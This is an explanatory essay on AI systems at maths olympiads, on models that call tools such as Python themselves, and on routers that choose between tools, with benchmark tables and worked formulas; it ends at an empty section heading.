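The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems over two days and asks for full proofs, each worth seven points. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry resembled the design that Karpas and colleagues had proposed. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry and AlphaProof handled the other problems, and both worked in formal languages after people had translated the questions. Together they solved four problems for 28 points, a silver-medal score (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), they solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days over others, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

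A year later, DeepMind used a single model, Gemini Deep Think. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit and without external tools. It earned 35 points and a gold medal. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes a post by Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, that described the conditions as "no tools or internet". Willison also records that the IMO had asked OpenAI about entering a version of the contest in Lean, and that OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language.

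The way OpenAI trained its math gold model is relevant to Sutton's argument. A team of three set out to train a model to think for hours about proofs, according to Scientific American. The researcher Jerry Tworek said that the same reinforcement learning system also helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. If so, one training method worked for several kinds of problem.

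The perfect scores arrived in July 2026.

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Outside software while solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Formal provers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | None |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | None |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Tools for judging and improving proofs, type undisclosed |
| 2026 | Huawei's Xiaoyi | 42 | Tools, type undisclosed |
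| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | None |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | None |

The Chinese companies RedNote and Huawei got most of the attention for their perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 students had full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, and Richard Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) treated RedNote's result as a first for AI. Neither result is clean evidence for a general reasoner. RedNote put a branch of its model inside purpose-built software that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them, according to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026). Huawei's entry was also an agent system. Daily News' *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* credits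 it with "tool collaboration" but gives no detail, so the tools may or may not have included a formal prover.

Claude Opus 5 is the better example. According to its system card, the document that reports a new model's test results, Anthropic gave it the six problems with no tools or surrounding software. The model wrote four separate solutions to each. A panel of three AI models accepted all 24, and human experts gave full marks to the one solution per problem that Anthropic had picked in advance for them to grade. The graders were Anthropic's and not the contest's, but 24 accepted solutions out of 24 are unlikely to be luck.

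Cline, which makes a coding agent, got 42 points from GPT-5.6 Sol with only a tool for submitting the answer. That figure is less reliable because Cline ran several attempts and used the scores to pick each model's best attempt on each problem.

Formal provers produced the 2024 medal, and by 2026 a general model could do better without a formal prover. Exact methods have also improved, at least in geometry. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a geometry prover that runs on ordinary processors without a neural network. Much of the difficulty in such proofs is adding an extra point to the diagram, and they found that adding points at random was already enough for silver-medal performance. The prover can't solve other kinds of olympiad problem.

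### Software that checks what a model has found

Mathematicians still use exact software alongside these models, increasingly to check a proof after a model has found it. AxiomProver, from the company Axiom Math, translates a problem into Lean and develops a proof there, and a separate checker verifies every step (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). Five leading journals have accepted papers built on its proofs.

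Working formally takes time. On the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for North American undergraduates, AxiomProver had solved 8 of the 12 problems when the competition ended and needed several more days for the other four, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. Axiom Math (2026) also reported a 2,054-line Lean proof that took 518 minutes to generate, for an argument that looks obvious when written informally.

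The extra work produces a proof that nobody has to take on trust. Anthropic needed three AI judges and a group of experts to establish that Claude's olympiad proofs were right, even though those problems, unlike new results, had published solutions to compare against. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, each with a Lean certificate, on problems that had stalled for at least a decade. A certificate shows that the proof is correct, but a human reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem.

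This arrangement keeps much of what the router's advocates wanted from exact tools, and the system doesn't have to choose a tool before trying the problem. It works only for problems whose answers software can check. Lean can't check, for example, whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, or what the dirham is worth today.

Claude Opus 5's scores with and without tools suggest which kinds of problems a strong general model can handle on its own. On 49 questions from recent mathematics papers, with four attempts at each, it scored 90.8 percent without tools and 91.3 percent with them, a difference of one answer in 196. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across dozens of subjects, search and code raised its score from 56.3 to 64.7 percent.

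Its weakest result without tools was 29.6 percent, on reading specialised charts. It scored 83.0 percent when it could crop the image and run code on it. Anthropic found that letting the model use tools on the charts also cost less than having it think more.

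## The case for a model that calls tools itself

Unlike a router, a model that calls tools itself can start working on a problem before choosing how to solve it. It can make a guess in text, test it with a short program and change its approach based on the result, and nobody has to label the question "arithmetic" or "logic" beforehand.

A model also has to use its tools well, as an example in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The problem was to count patterns, treating rotated and reflected copies as the same. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Thinking worked in text and got 2420 / 32 = 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. It then called Python once, as a final check, with a program that made the same wrong assumptions. The program dropped the fraction, and the model answered 75. A version of the same model that Cheng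 and colleagues had trained to use Python ran code throughout, used each result in its next step, and got the right answer, 88.

The case for a model that calls tools itself depends on whether it can learn when to call a tool and how to use the result.

### Toolformer's filter

In early 2023 the main obstacle was a lack of examples of tool calls. Ordinary text doesn't contain them, and paying people to add them is expensive. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way for a model to produce its own examples. The researchers used GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a question-answering system and a translator.

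Given a few demonstrations, GPT-J proposed places for tool calls in ordinary web text. In "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", for instance, it might propose dividing 400 by 1400 just before "29%". Software ran each call, and a filter then kept or discarded it.

The filter checks whether the call makes the following words easier to predict. A model's *loss* on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a low loss means that the model expected it. Let *L*⁺ be the loss on the following text when the model sees both the call and its result. Let *L*⁻ be the lower of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. The filter keeps the call only if

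*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold. The version without a result is there because the call itself can give something away. Seeing "400 / 1400" already hints that a percentage is coming. The loss covers only the next five tokens, with weights that fall from a third for the first to a fifteenth for the fifth, so a call has to help almost immediately.

As an invented example, suppose "29" is a single token, and GPT-J gives it a probability of 5 percent with no call, 10 percent with the call alone and 90 percent with the call and its result, while the probabilities of the other tokens don't change. The lower of the two comparison losses comes from the 10 percent case. The difference is ln(0.90 / 0.10), or about 2.2, and multiplying by the weight of one third gives 0.73, so the call passes a threshold of 0.5 but not 1.0. In the real data, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the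 number of calculator examples from 3,680 to 138.

Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J further on the same web text with the surviving calls inserted. On three tests that ask for a missing fact, the resulting model scored 5 to 19 points higher than the best version of GPT-J without tools. It also beat GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger.

Toolformer showed that a model can learn to write useful calls. It is much weaker evidence that a model can judge when to call, because the software started a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten likeliest next tokens. On the missing-fact tests, the model called the question-answering tool 98.1 percent of the time. It could make only one call per question, so it couldn't call again after seeing a result. The filter on its training data kept calls that made existing text more predictable, which is only a proxy for answering correctly.

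### Reinforcement learning with a tool in the loop

Newer methods reward the model directly for the right answer. Cheng and colleagues describe the process as a series of turns. At each turn, the state consists of the question, the history of everything written so far, and the *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the model's code runs. The model then writes either text or code. If it writes code, the sandbox runs it and adds the output or error message to the history. Variables stay in the sandbox, so later programs can build on earlier ones.

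This continues until the model gives a final answer or runs out of turns. A checker then scores the answer, and the model gets no other reward, even for calling a tool. Training then works as in GRPO, so the model runs code early more often if the attempts that do so tend to be right.

One complication is that Python wrote part of the transcript. The probability of a whole transcript is the probability of the tokens the model wrote, multiplied by the probability that the sandbox returned those outputs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The sandbox's part doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it vanishes when the training procedure works out how to change them:

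∇ log *p*(transcript) = Σ ∇ log π(*y*ₜ | everything before *y*ₜ), summed only over tokens *y*ₜ that the model wrote.

Here π is the probability the model gives to a token. If the sum included the tool's output, training would push the model to predict what Python prints, even though Python already supplies it. Developers therefore *mask* the output, leaving it out of the loss while still letting the model read it. Lin and Xu (2025) report in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that Search-R1, a 2025 system that trained models to use a search engine, masked the retrieved text and that this made training more stable.

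Even with masking, the model has to continue from text it would never have written itself, and Cheng and colleagues found that this made it produce very improbable tokens more often. Their training collapsed when they split each batch of attempts into four successive updates, because by the later updates the model had changed from the one that made the attempts. Updating only on fresh attempts stopped the collapse.

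Adding a reward for tool use can make training unstable, as it did when Lin and Xu tried a bonus for correct answers that ran code early. The problem arose in groups where every attempt was right. GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average, which cancels the reward for being right in those groups and leaves only the bonus. About half of the correct attempts then count as worse than average, just because they called Python later.

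They fixed this by adding a small, capped adjustment after the comparison with the average, so that a correct attempt could never get a negative weight. With this change, Qwen3-8B made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3. Its accuracy stayed the same, so making too few calls was not what had held it back.

### A full recipe from May 2026

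Cheng and colleagues wanted to teach models that already reasoned well in text to use Python without weakening that ability. They used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters. Both almost never called Python when it was available, and just having access to it lowered their scores. The researchers first trained the models to imitate a stronger model's transcripts, then used reinforcement learning.

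The choice of teacher depended more on coding style than on accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 both scored 99.2 percent on AIME 2025, a contest for American high-school students. GPT-OSS wrote many short pieces of code that reused earlier variables, while MiniMax wrote long programs that started from scratch. The 4B model did better after copying GPT-OSS than after copying MiniMax, and its answers were about half as long. Cheng and colleagues think that a small model can write short snippets reliably but tends to make mistakes in long programs and then spend its effort debugging them.

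They also kept only problems on which the teacher did much better with Python than without. This raised the 4B model's score on a Harvard–MIT contest to 75.0 percent, from 69.6 percent with randomly chosen problems.

The worst side effect was that the 4B model forgot some of its ability to solve problems without tools. After it was trained to imitate only transcripts with tools, its score without tools on BeyondAIME, a harder set of contest problems, fell from 54.3 to 34.1 percent. With no sandbox available, it still wrote Python programs, invented their output and reasoned from that. In one case it repeated nearly the same line more than 1,500 times until it ran out of space. Mixing text-only transcripts into the training brought the score back up to 49.0 percent.

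The length of the imitation stage also mattered. Reinforcement learning collapsed when the 30B model started it after one pass through the imitation data, and also after sixteen passes, although the sixteen-pass model had the higher accuracy at that point. It worked after eight passes. The reinforcement learning used 4,325 difficult olympiad-style problems, each attempted both with and without Python.

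The results for the 30B model, in percent correct:

| Benchmark | Before training, no tools | After training, no tools | After training, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (Harvard–MIT contest) | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad problems with short answers) | 66.1 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| APEX 2025 (very hard olympiad problems) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
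| Reported average | 67.1 | 72.8 | 81.9 |

The last row presumably gives more weight to the larger sets, since it isn't a plain mean of the rows above it. Cheng and colleagues put the gain at 14.8 points by comparing the first column with the last, but 5.7 of those points came from training that made the model better without any tool. The second and third columns are a cleaner comparison because the weights, questions, number of attempts and length limit are the same in both. Between those columns, Python added 9.1 points, and 10.5 for the 4B model.

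Python improved the 30B model's score a lot, and by more than extra size did. With Python, it scored 82.5 percent on BeyondAIME, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model working in text, scored 76.8 percent. The gain is probably smaller for the strongest models, since tools barely changed Claude Opus 5's score on questions from recent mathematics papers.

Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label the purpose of the code in each solved problem. Trying small cases to spot a pattern and searching through possibilities were more common than exact arithmetic, so a calculator could not have replaced the sandbox here. A router in front of the model would have had trouble arranging such experiments, because the need for them only appears partway through the work.

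### Why tools should widen what a model can solve

Lin and Xu argue that these gains have a theoretical basis. They start from other researchers' result that reinforcement learning on text can only change how often a model produces a transcript it could already produce, and they argue that a tool removes this limit.

The proof uses a *random oracle*, an imaginary black box that gives every input its own random string of *m* bits. If a problem asks for the box's output on some input, a model that can query the box always gets the answer, while a model that can't has to guess. The guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which for 100 bits is less than one in a billion billion billion.

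The proof is sound, but the text-only model fails here because it lacks information that it could not work out by reasoning. Querying the random oracle is therefore more like looking up today's dirham exchange rate than like multiplying, so the proof is little evidence of whether Python helps with mathematics.

The argument from length is more useful. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while checking them in text takes at least one token per number and usually many more. Under the 16,384-token limit in Lin and Xu's experiments, a model working in text could check at most about 16,000 numbers. Whatever the limit, a large enough problem will fit within it only if the method is written as code. This doesn't conflict with the theory that a chain of thought can in principle carry out any polynomial-time computation, because a polynomial number of tokens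 can still be far more than a model can write.

The theorem is about methods, however, and a problem can be solved by more than one. A model can't feasibly add the whole numbers up to ten million one by one in text, but if it knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1) / 2, it can get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. So Python widens the set of solvable problems only where no shortcut exists or the model can't find one.

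Lin and Xu's argument also depends on the claim that a model with tools can do everything it could do without them, by not calling any. That holds for an ideal model, but the Qwen3 models that scored lower when Python was available show that real models don't ignore their tools perfectly.

To test the theory, Lin and Xu let Qwen3-8B attempt each of 512 hard olympiad problems 256 times, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Of the 512 problems, the model solved 15.4 percent only with Python and 1.8 percent only in text. This scoring again assumes an oracle that picks out the right attempt, so the figures measure what the model can solve within 256 attempts, not how often a user would get a right answer.

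The two models also differed in training, since the one with Python had been through reinforcement learning and the one without was the original Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu can reply that a trained text model might not have done better, because earlier work found that text-only reinforcement learning improved the first attempt without solving more problems over hundreds of attempts. That is plausible, but it would have been easy to test a trained text model as well.

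Python gave a lead of about nine points even on abstract problems, where the researchers expected code to be of little use. On one such problem, the model got √3 as a candidate answer from a simple example and tested it numerically on other examples before turning to an algebraic proof.

### Calls that nobody needed

Models that call tools themselves also call them unnecessarily, which adds expense and delay. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a benchmark called When2Tool. Its tasks cover calculation, factual knowledge and following a procedure step by step, each at easy, medium and hard levels. The factual questions range from the capital of France to facts about invented places, which no model could know. The paper tests six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, none of which is near the frontier now.

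With no special instructions, the models called tools freely. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy questions. Sun and colleagues tried telling the models to use tools sparingly, and also tried making them reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on 2,250 questions. The last row is for a method that uses the model's internal state.

| Approach | Correct (%) | Tool calls |
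|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 93.7 | 2,211 |
| "Only if necessary" | 93.5 | 2,175 |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | 77.3 | 1,020 |
| Reason first, no other instruction | 92.0 | 1,589 |
| Reason first, and use sparingly | 85.5 | 1,034 |
| Probe (below) | 92.4 | 1,227 |

The mild instruction changed almost nothing, and the strong one, "use sparingly", removed necessary calls along with needless ones. Averaged over the six models, the strong instruction lowered scores by 6.3 points on easy questions and 11.1 on hard ones, even though it removed fewer calls from the hard ones.

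Reasoning first helped Qwen3-14B, which made 28 percent fewer calls while losing 1.7 points. But it also made the model write more, and it failed with the Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent because it described the call it was going to make but never made a valid one.

Sun and colleagues next asked whether the information was still present inside the model. They had each model answer 900 training questions without tools and labelled each question by whether the model failed. They then ran each question through the model once and recorded the *hidden state*, the numbers that each layer passes on, at the question's last token, before the model had written anything. On these numbers they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of them to predict whether the model will need a tool.

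On new questions, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen question that needs a tool above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

They set a threshold on the probe's output and used it to choose how the model's reply began. If the probe predicted no need for a tool, the reply began "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise it began by saying that it needed one. The model continued from there and could still reverse that decision. Averaged over the six models, this removed about as many calls as "use sparingly" did, and scores fell by 1.7 points instead of 8.4. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than the average, losing nearly ten points.

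The title's claim that models "already know" goes further than the evidence. Hard questions in When2Tool can be recognised by their trillion-sized numbers and unfamiliar names, so a classifier that read only the text of the question might do nearly as well as the probe, but the comparisons don't include one. Sun and colleagues concede that they haven't shown the probe to be independent of such cues. In the probe's favour, it also separated questions within a single difficulty level, scoring 0.83 or higher. Without retraining, it scored 0.68 to 0.80 on six existing sets of factual questions, which is better than chance but well below its score on When2Tool.

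On those sets, probes trained on each set's own questions cut Qwen3-4B's searches by 6 to 56 percent, mostly without losing accuracy. For each set, Sun and colleagues reported the threshold that did best on the scored questions, so the savings would probably be smaller on new ones.

The probe is also, in effect, a router, because it chooses a route before the model answers. It differs from the router on the Raspberry Pi mainly in that it uses the model's internal numbers, while that router used the words of the question. The two positions are therefore closer than the debate suggests.

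A model can also choose for itself when to call a tool. In *TAC-CoT* (Do, Bae and colleagues, 2026), a small model reasons in short bursts. After each one, it compares its scores for starting a tool call and for answering, and does whichever scores higher. With Qwen3-4B, a calculator raised the average on three sets of word problems from 71.3 to 74.5 percent, and Wikipedia search raised the average on three sets of factual questions from 31.2 to 60.6 percent. Some of the gain from search is artificial, because without it the model had to write the missing search results itself. Even so, the value of a tool clearly depends much more on the kind of task than on how well the model decides when to call it.

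### Frontier scores with and without tools

The strongest models now routinely come with tools, which makes it hard to find out how much the tools add. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its newest public model, gives a score of 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools but no score without them. The same page lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.2 percent with tools and has no figure for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

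Pairs of scores do exist for slightly older Claude models. Those for Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from the software company Vellum, which took them from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1. Those for Mythos Preview come from *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a web page of notes on how Anthropic ran the test.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
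| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not given | 74.2 | unknown |

Mythos Preview's run with tools also had *context compaction*, which condenses earlier work every 50,000 tokens so that the model can keep going, up to 3 million tokens in total. The longer run might have raised the score even without search or code. Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on one, which would tend to lower the score. The 7.9-point gap therefore reflects the combined effect of these differences, and the other gaps in the table may also reflect more than tools.

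The gap seems to be closing, but the figures aren't consistent enough to be sure. The scores given earlier for Claude Opus 5 put its gap at 8.4 points instead of 7.0. The published figure for Fable 5.2 also doesn't show how much of its jump to 74.2 percent came from better tool use and how much from greater knowledge.

Claude Opus 5 gained most from tools on chart reading, and models have since become much better at it without them. On the chart-reading test Chartography, Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at 44.8 percent without tools and Fable 5.2, released ten weeks later, at 73.4 percent, also without tools.

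An exam of separate questions may also understate how much tools help these models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A proof checker is useful at nearly every step of such a job, and one routing decision at the start could not cover them all.

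## Telling which kind of problem has arrived

Exact tools help only if something recognises that a question needs one, and a separate router has to do this from the question alone. Routers look nearly perfect when each kind of question comes in its own style. They do much worse when the wording doesn't indicate the kind of question, and the usual tests can fail to show this.

### Four ways to build a router

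| Router | Information it uses | Cost per question | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Keywords, symbols and patterns | Well under a millisecond | Wording that nobody foresaw |
| Classifier on text embeddings | The overall meaning and style of the text | One call to a small network | Questions unlike the training examples |
| Language model | The question and a description of each route | At least one model call | Misleading cues, or a habit of choosing one route |
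| Threshold set from past accuracy | A few measurements, such as a table's length | A count, or a few dozen tokens | A new model or new kind of data makes it out of date |

Rules take almost no compute to run, and on the Raspberry Pi they sorted four kinds of question perfectly. They can do much worse with more routes and freer wording. *Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2025) tested this with *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights that each make a general model better at one job, such as writing shell commands. Keyword matching picked a suitable adapter for 48.3 percent of queries when there were five adapters, and for 31.7 percent when there were 30. A language model that read a description of each adapter did so for 100 and 98.3 percent of the same queries. Both tests were small, with 29 queries for five adapters and 60 for 30.

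An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zhou and colleagues computed a 1,536-number embedding of each task and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings to predict the best of six ways of answering. This router takes little computation to run but a lot to prepare. They ran all six ways on each of 761 tasks, 4,566 runs per model, and labeled each task with the cheapest way that gave a right answer. That left about 400 training tasks for each model. They trained a separate classifier for each model because the best way of answering depends on what the model can already do.

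Asking a language model to choose the route requires no labelled examples, and adding a route only means describing it, but the model needs good judgement. When Zhou and colleagues let each model choose, Qwen3-30B picked the loop of reasoning and tool calls for 48 percent of tasks, while the trained router picked it for about 16 percent. Weaker models often chose tools even for questions they could have answered from memory. GPT-5 chose much like the trained router, and both picked a direct answer about 65 percent of the time.

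Identifying the kind of problem can also be slow if the router needs the problem in a special form. *SymbolLKG*, which chooses between logic solvers, first has a model turn the text into a graph of its facts, rules and constraints. This takes 29 seconds on average, out of about two minutes per problem.

A system can choose a route by comparing a measurement with a threshold instead of making a judgement. *TableRoute* (2026) uses a threshold on table size to decide whether a model should read a whole table or work from a reduced version. The developers measure the model's accuracy on whole tables of increasing size, separately for questions that need light and heavy operations. They set the threshold at the size up to which accuracy reliably stays within 10 points of its level on short tables. When a new question arrives, the system counts the table's tokens and compares the count with the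 stored threshold, so it doesn't need an extra model call to choose the route.

The router of Xia and colleagues measures the *entropy* of each of the model's first 64 tokens, −Σ *p* log *p* over all the tokens that could come next. Entropy is low when one token is much more likely than the rest. The system switches to a full chain of thought if entropy falls steadily, and asks for a direct answer if it rises. It also uses a limit on total entropy, which has to be reset for each model because it varies from 10 for one 4-billion-parameter model to 39 for a 32-billion one.

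One version of this router also writes a direct answer whenever it has chosen a longer one, then uses the answer key to choose between them. Xia and colleagues report separately that this adds as much as 4.9 points.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the computation

The 60 queries that Shekar and Krishnan wrote by hand contained obvious clues, such as the word "regex" in those for the adapter that writes regular expressions (search patterns for text). They then tried 100 queries from each of six existing benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, where most queries contained a word such as "redact" or "grep", the router chose the matching adapter 93 to 97 percent of the time.

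The other two benchmarks had no such words. One contained ordinary questions whose expected answer was a query in SPARQL, a language for databases of linked facts. The router chose the SPARQL adapter for 23 percent of them. The other contained requests that should have led to a function call, and the router chose the right adapter for 1 percent of them.

Shekar and Krishnan defend these results by arguing that someone who asks "Who was Caspar David Friedrich's student?" wants a name, not a SPARQL query. That is fair for the SPARQL questions, but not for another of their examples, "Find me a flight from SFO to JFK", which no model can fulfill from memory. So the 1 percent looks like a real failure to notice that a request needs a tool. The 23 percent is less certain, because they also report 95 percent on SPARQL questions for a version that applies rules before asking the model, and the two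 figures are hard to reconcile.

Clue words can also mislead a router when the question doesn't need the route they suggest. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) reports that adding mathematical or coding keywords to other kinds of queries, such as writing and role-play, changed 98 percent of routing decisions on average. Those routers were choosing between a strong and a weak model, but a router that sends anything with mathematical words to a calculator would have the same weakness.

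A mixed benchmark can reward this behaviour. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers, in 14 settings, on 800 questions from 17 benchmarks. These routers choose between models to save money. None did better than picking at random between two well-chosen models at the same cost. Most sent nearly all of a given benchmark's questions to a single model, and within a benchmark they were hardly more likely to send the harder questions to a stronger model.

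A router can score well by recognizing which benchmark a question comes from, because benchmarks differ in difficulty. But if the mathematics questions in its training set are hard, it learns to send every mathematics question to the strong model, including trivial ones.

This is less of a problem for choosing tools than for choosing models. Questions within a benchmark vary in difficulty, but every question in a set of multiplications can go to the calculator, so recognising the set is enough to choose the tool. Recognising the set doesn't help after the test, when people type questions that don't resemble any benchmark.

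The routers of Zhou and colleagues show how hard it is to tell whether a router recognizes the kind of problem or the benchmark it came from. One version used 22 hand-made features, including the dataset's name, and in effect learned which way of answering worked best for each dataset. A version that used embeddings of the text scored 1.8 points higher with GPT-5, a difference of about four of the roughly 230 test tasks. But the training and test tasks came from the same ten benchmarks, so the embeddings could also have captured each benchmark's style.

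A better test leaves a whole dataset out of training. *RAGCompass* (2026), which introduces a router that chooses between search methods, trains the router on three datasets and tests it on a fourth. This also removes a quarter of the training data, so as a control the paper trains the router on three datasets and tests it on new questions from those same three. The smaller training set reduced performance only slightly, so a loss on the fourth dataset mostly reflects its unfamiliar questions and documents.

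### When the "right" route is a convention

Scoring a router requires knowing which route is right for each question. SymbolLKG (August 2026) assigned the right route by dataset. Its test shuffled together 500 problems, 100 from each of five sets, and had Llama-3.3-70B choose between the solvers Z3, Prover9 and Pyke. Every problem in a set had the same correct solver, based on what each solver was intended for in the system. The last column gives the share of right answers from a separate test of the whole system.

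| Problem set | "Correct" engine | Sent to that engine (%) | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT (law-school admission puzzles) | Z3 | 100 | 57.9 |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | Z3 | 100 | 90.8 |
| FOLIO (first-order logic) | Prover9 | 85 | 71.4 |
| ProofWriter (chains of rules) | Prover9 | 92 | 73.6 |
| ProntoQA (simple chains of rules) | Pyke | 53 | 100 |
| Average | | 86 | 78.7 |

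The router did worst on ProntoQA, even though the system answered every question there correctly. ProntoQA uses *Horn rules*, which draw a single conclusion from one or more conditions, such as "every cat is an animal". Pyke and Prover9 can both chain such rules, and in most of the cases counted as routing errors, the router had sent the problem to Prover9. If either engine counted as correct on ProntoQA, the router's overall score would rise from 86 percent to as much as 95 percent.

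The router made no mistakes on the law-school puzzles, yet more than 40 percent of the answers were wrong. Choosing Z3 is easy, but the model then has to translate each puzzle into constraints that Z3 can read, which is harder.

Formatting may also partly explain the perfect scores. The router's instructions tell the model to choose Z3 for a "question with multiple choices", and both Z3 sets are multiple-choice. The researchers attribute the scores to the constraints in the graph, such as one thing coming before another, but the test can't separate these explanations. They do say that the wording "true, false, or uncertain" steers the router towards Prover9 on FOLIO and ProofWriter.

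A route that seems sensible can lower the score. Shekar and Krishnan gave their router 198 graduate-level science questions, for which it had no purpose-built adapter. It sent 168 of them to an adapter trained to write out its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 33.8 to 13.1 percent because the adapter wrote long explanations and the scoring program accepted only a final letter in a fixed format.

Labeling each question by the routes that actually solve it is better. Zhou and colleagues did this, but they ran each route only once per question, so some of their labels reflect chance.

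### How many examples a router needs

A router also has to learn which action suits which questions, and finer distinctions take more examples. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, worked out how many. The "regime" in their title means a statistical situation, such as having too little data, and has nothing to do with kinds of computation. Their systems could answer directly, take a closer look before answering, pass the question to a larger model, or decline to answer. They compared four kinds of router:

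- A *fixed action* treats every question the same way.
- *Routing by group* sorts questions into a few groups and uses the best action for each.
- *Routing by individual question* predicts the best action from details of each question, such as how confident the model is.
- *Routing by outside signal* follows an extra source of information when that source is confident, and otherwise falls back on one of the simpler methods.

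Each kind of router can do everything the simpler kinds can, so with unlimited data the most flexible would never do worse than the others. With a few hundred examples, however, a flexible router can learn patterns that are there only by chance.

The formula for the number of examples describes a simple per-question router. It scores each question by how likely the model is to get it right, lets the model answer the high-scoring ones, and sends the rest to a fallback such as declining to answer. This helps only if the model would have got enough of the diverted questions wrong. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs 0.6. Then the router breaks even when 60 percent of the diverted questions are ones the model would have got wrong. The number of labelled examples needed to tell whether the router helps is

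*n* = 2*α*(1 − *α*) · log(2/*δ*) / (*q* *β*²)

- *n* is the number of labelled examples.
- *α* is the AUROC of the score, the chance that it ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong.
- *β* is the margin by which *α* exceeds the break-even point, which is 0.6 in the example.
- *q* is the share of questions that the router diverts.
- *δ* is the accepted risk that the data will give the wrong verdict on whether the router helps.
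- log is the natural logarithm.

Only the *nq* diverted examples are evidence of whether diverting helps, and the share of mistakes among them has a standard error of about √(*α*(1 − *α*) / *nq*). For a 5 percent risk, the margin must be about 2.7 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives the formula.

With *α* = 0.75, *q* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.05, the numerator is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 3.69, or about 1.38. If *β* is 0.05, the denominator is 0.3 × 0.0025 = 0.00075, and the router needs about 1,840 examples. If *β* is 0.2, the denominator is 0.012, and about 115 examples are enough. Because the margin *β* is squared, a margin a quarter of the size needs 16 times as many examples. In simulations, 43 to 69 percent of the number given by the formula was enough, so the formula somewhat overestimates how many are needed.

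The roughly 400 training tasks of Zhou and colleagues would meet this standard only if the margin were about 0.11 or more. The comparison is rough because their router chose among six ways of answering, while the formula covers only two actions.

Routing by group requires groups that are large enough and have a clear best action, but it doesn't require a reliable score for each question. The gain is the sum over groups of each group's share of the questions multiplied by the improvement within it. In one benchmark, a single group with 27.4 percent of the questions accounted for all the gain. Its best action lowered the group's average loss by 0.170 compared with the best fixed action, so the expected gain was 0.274 × 0.170, or 0.047. The measured gain was 0.048.

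### What happened on the benchmarks

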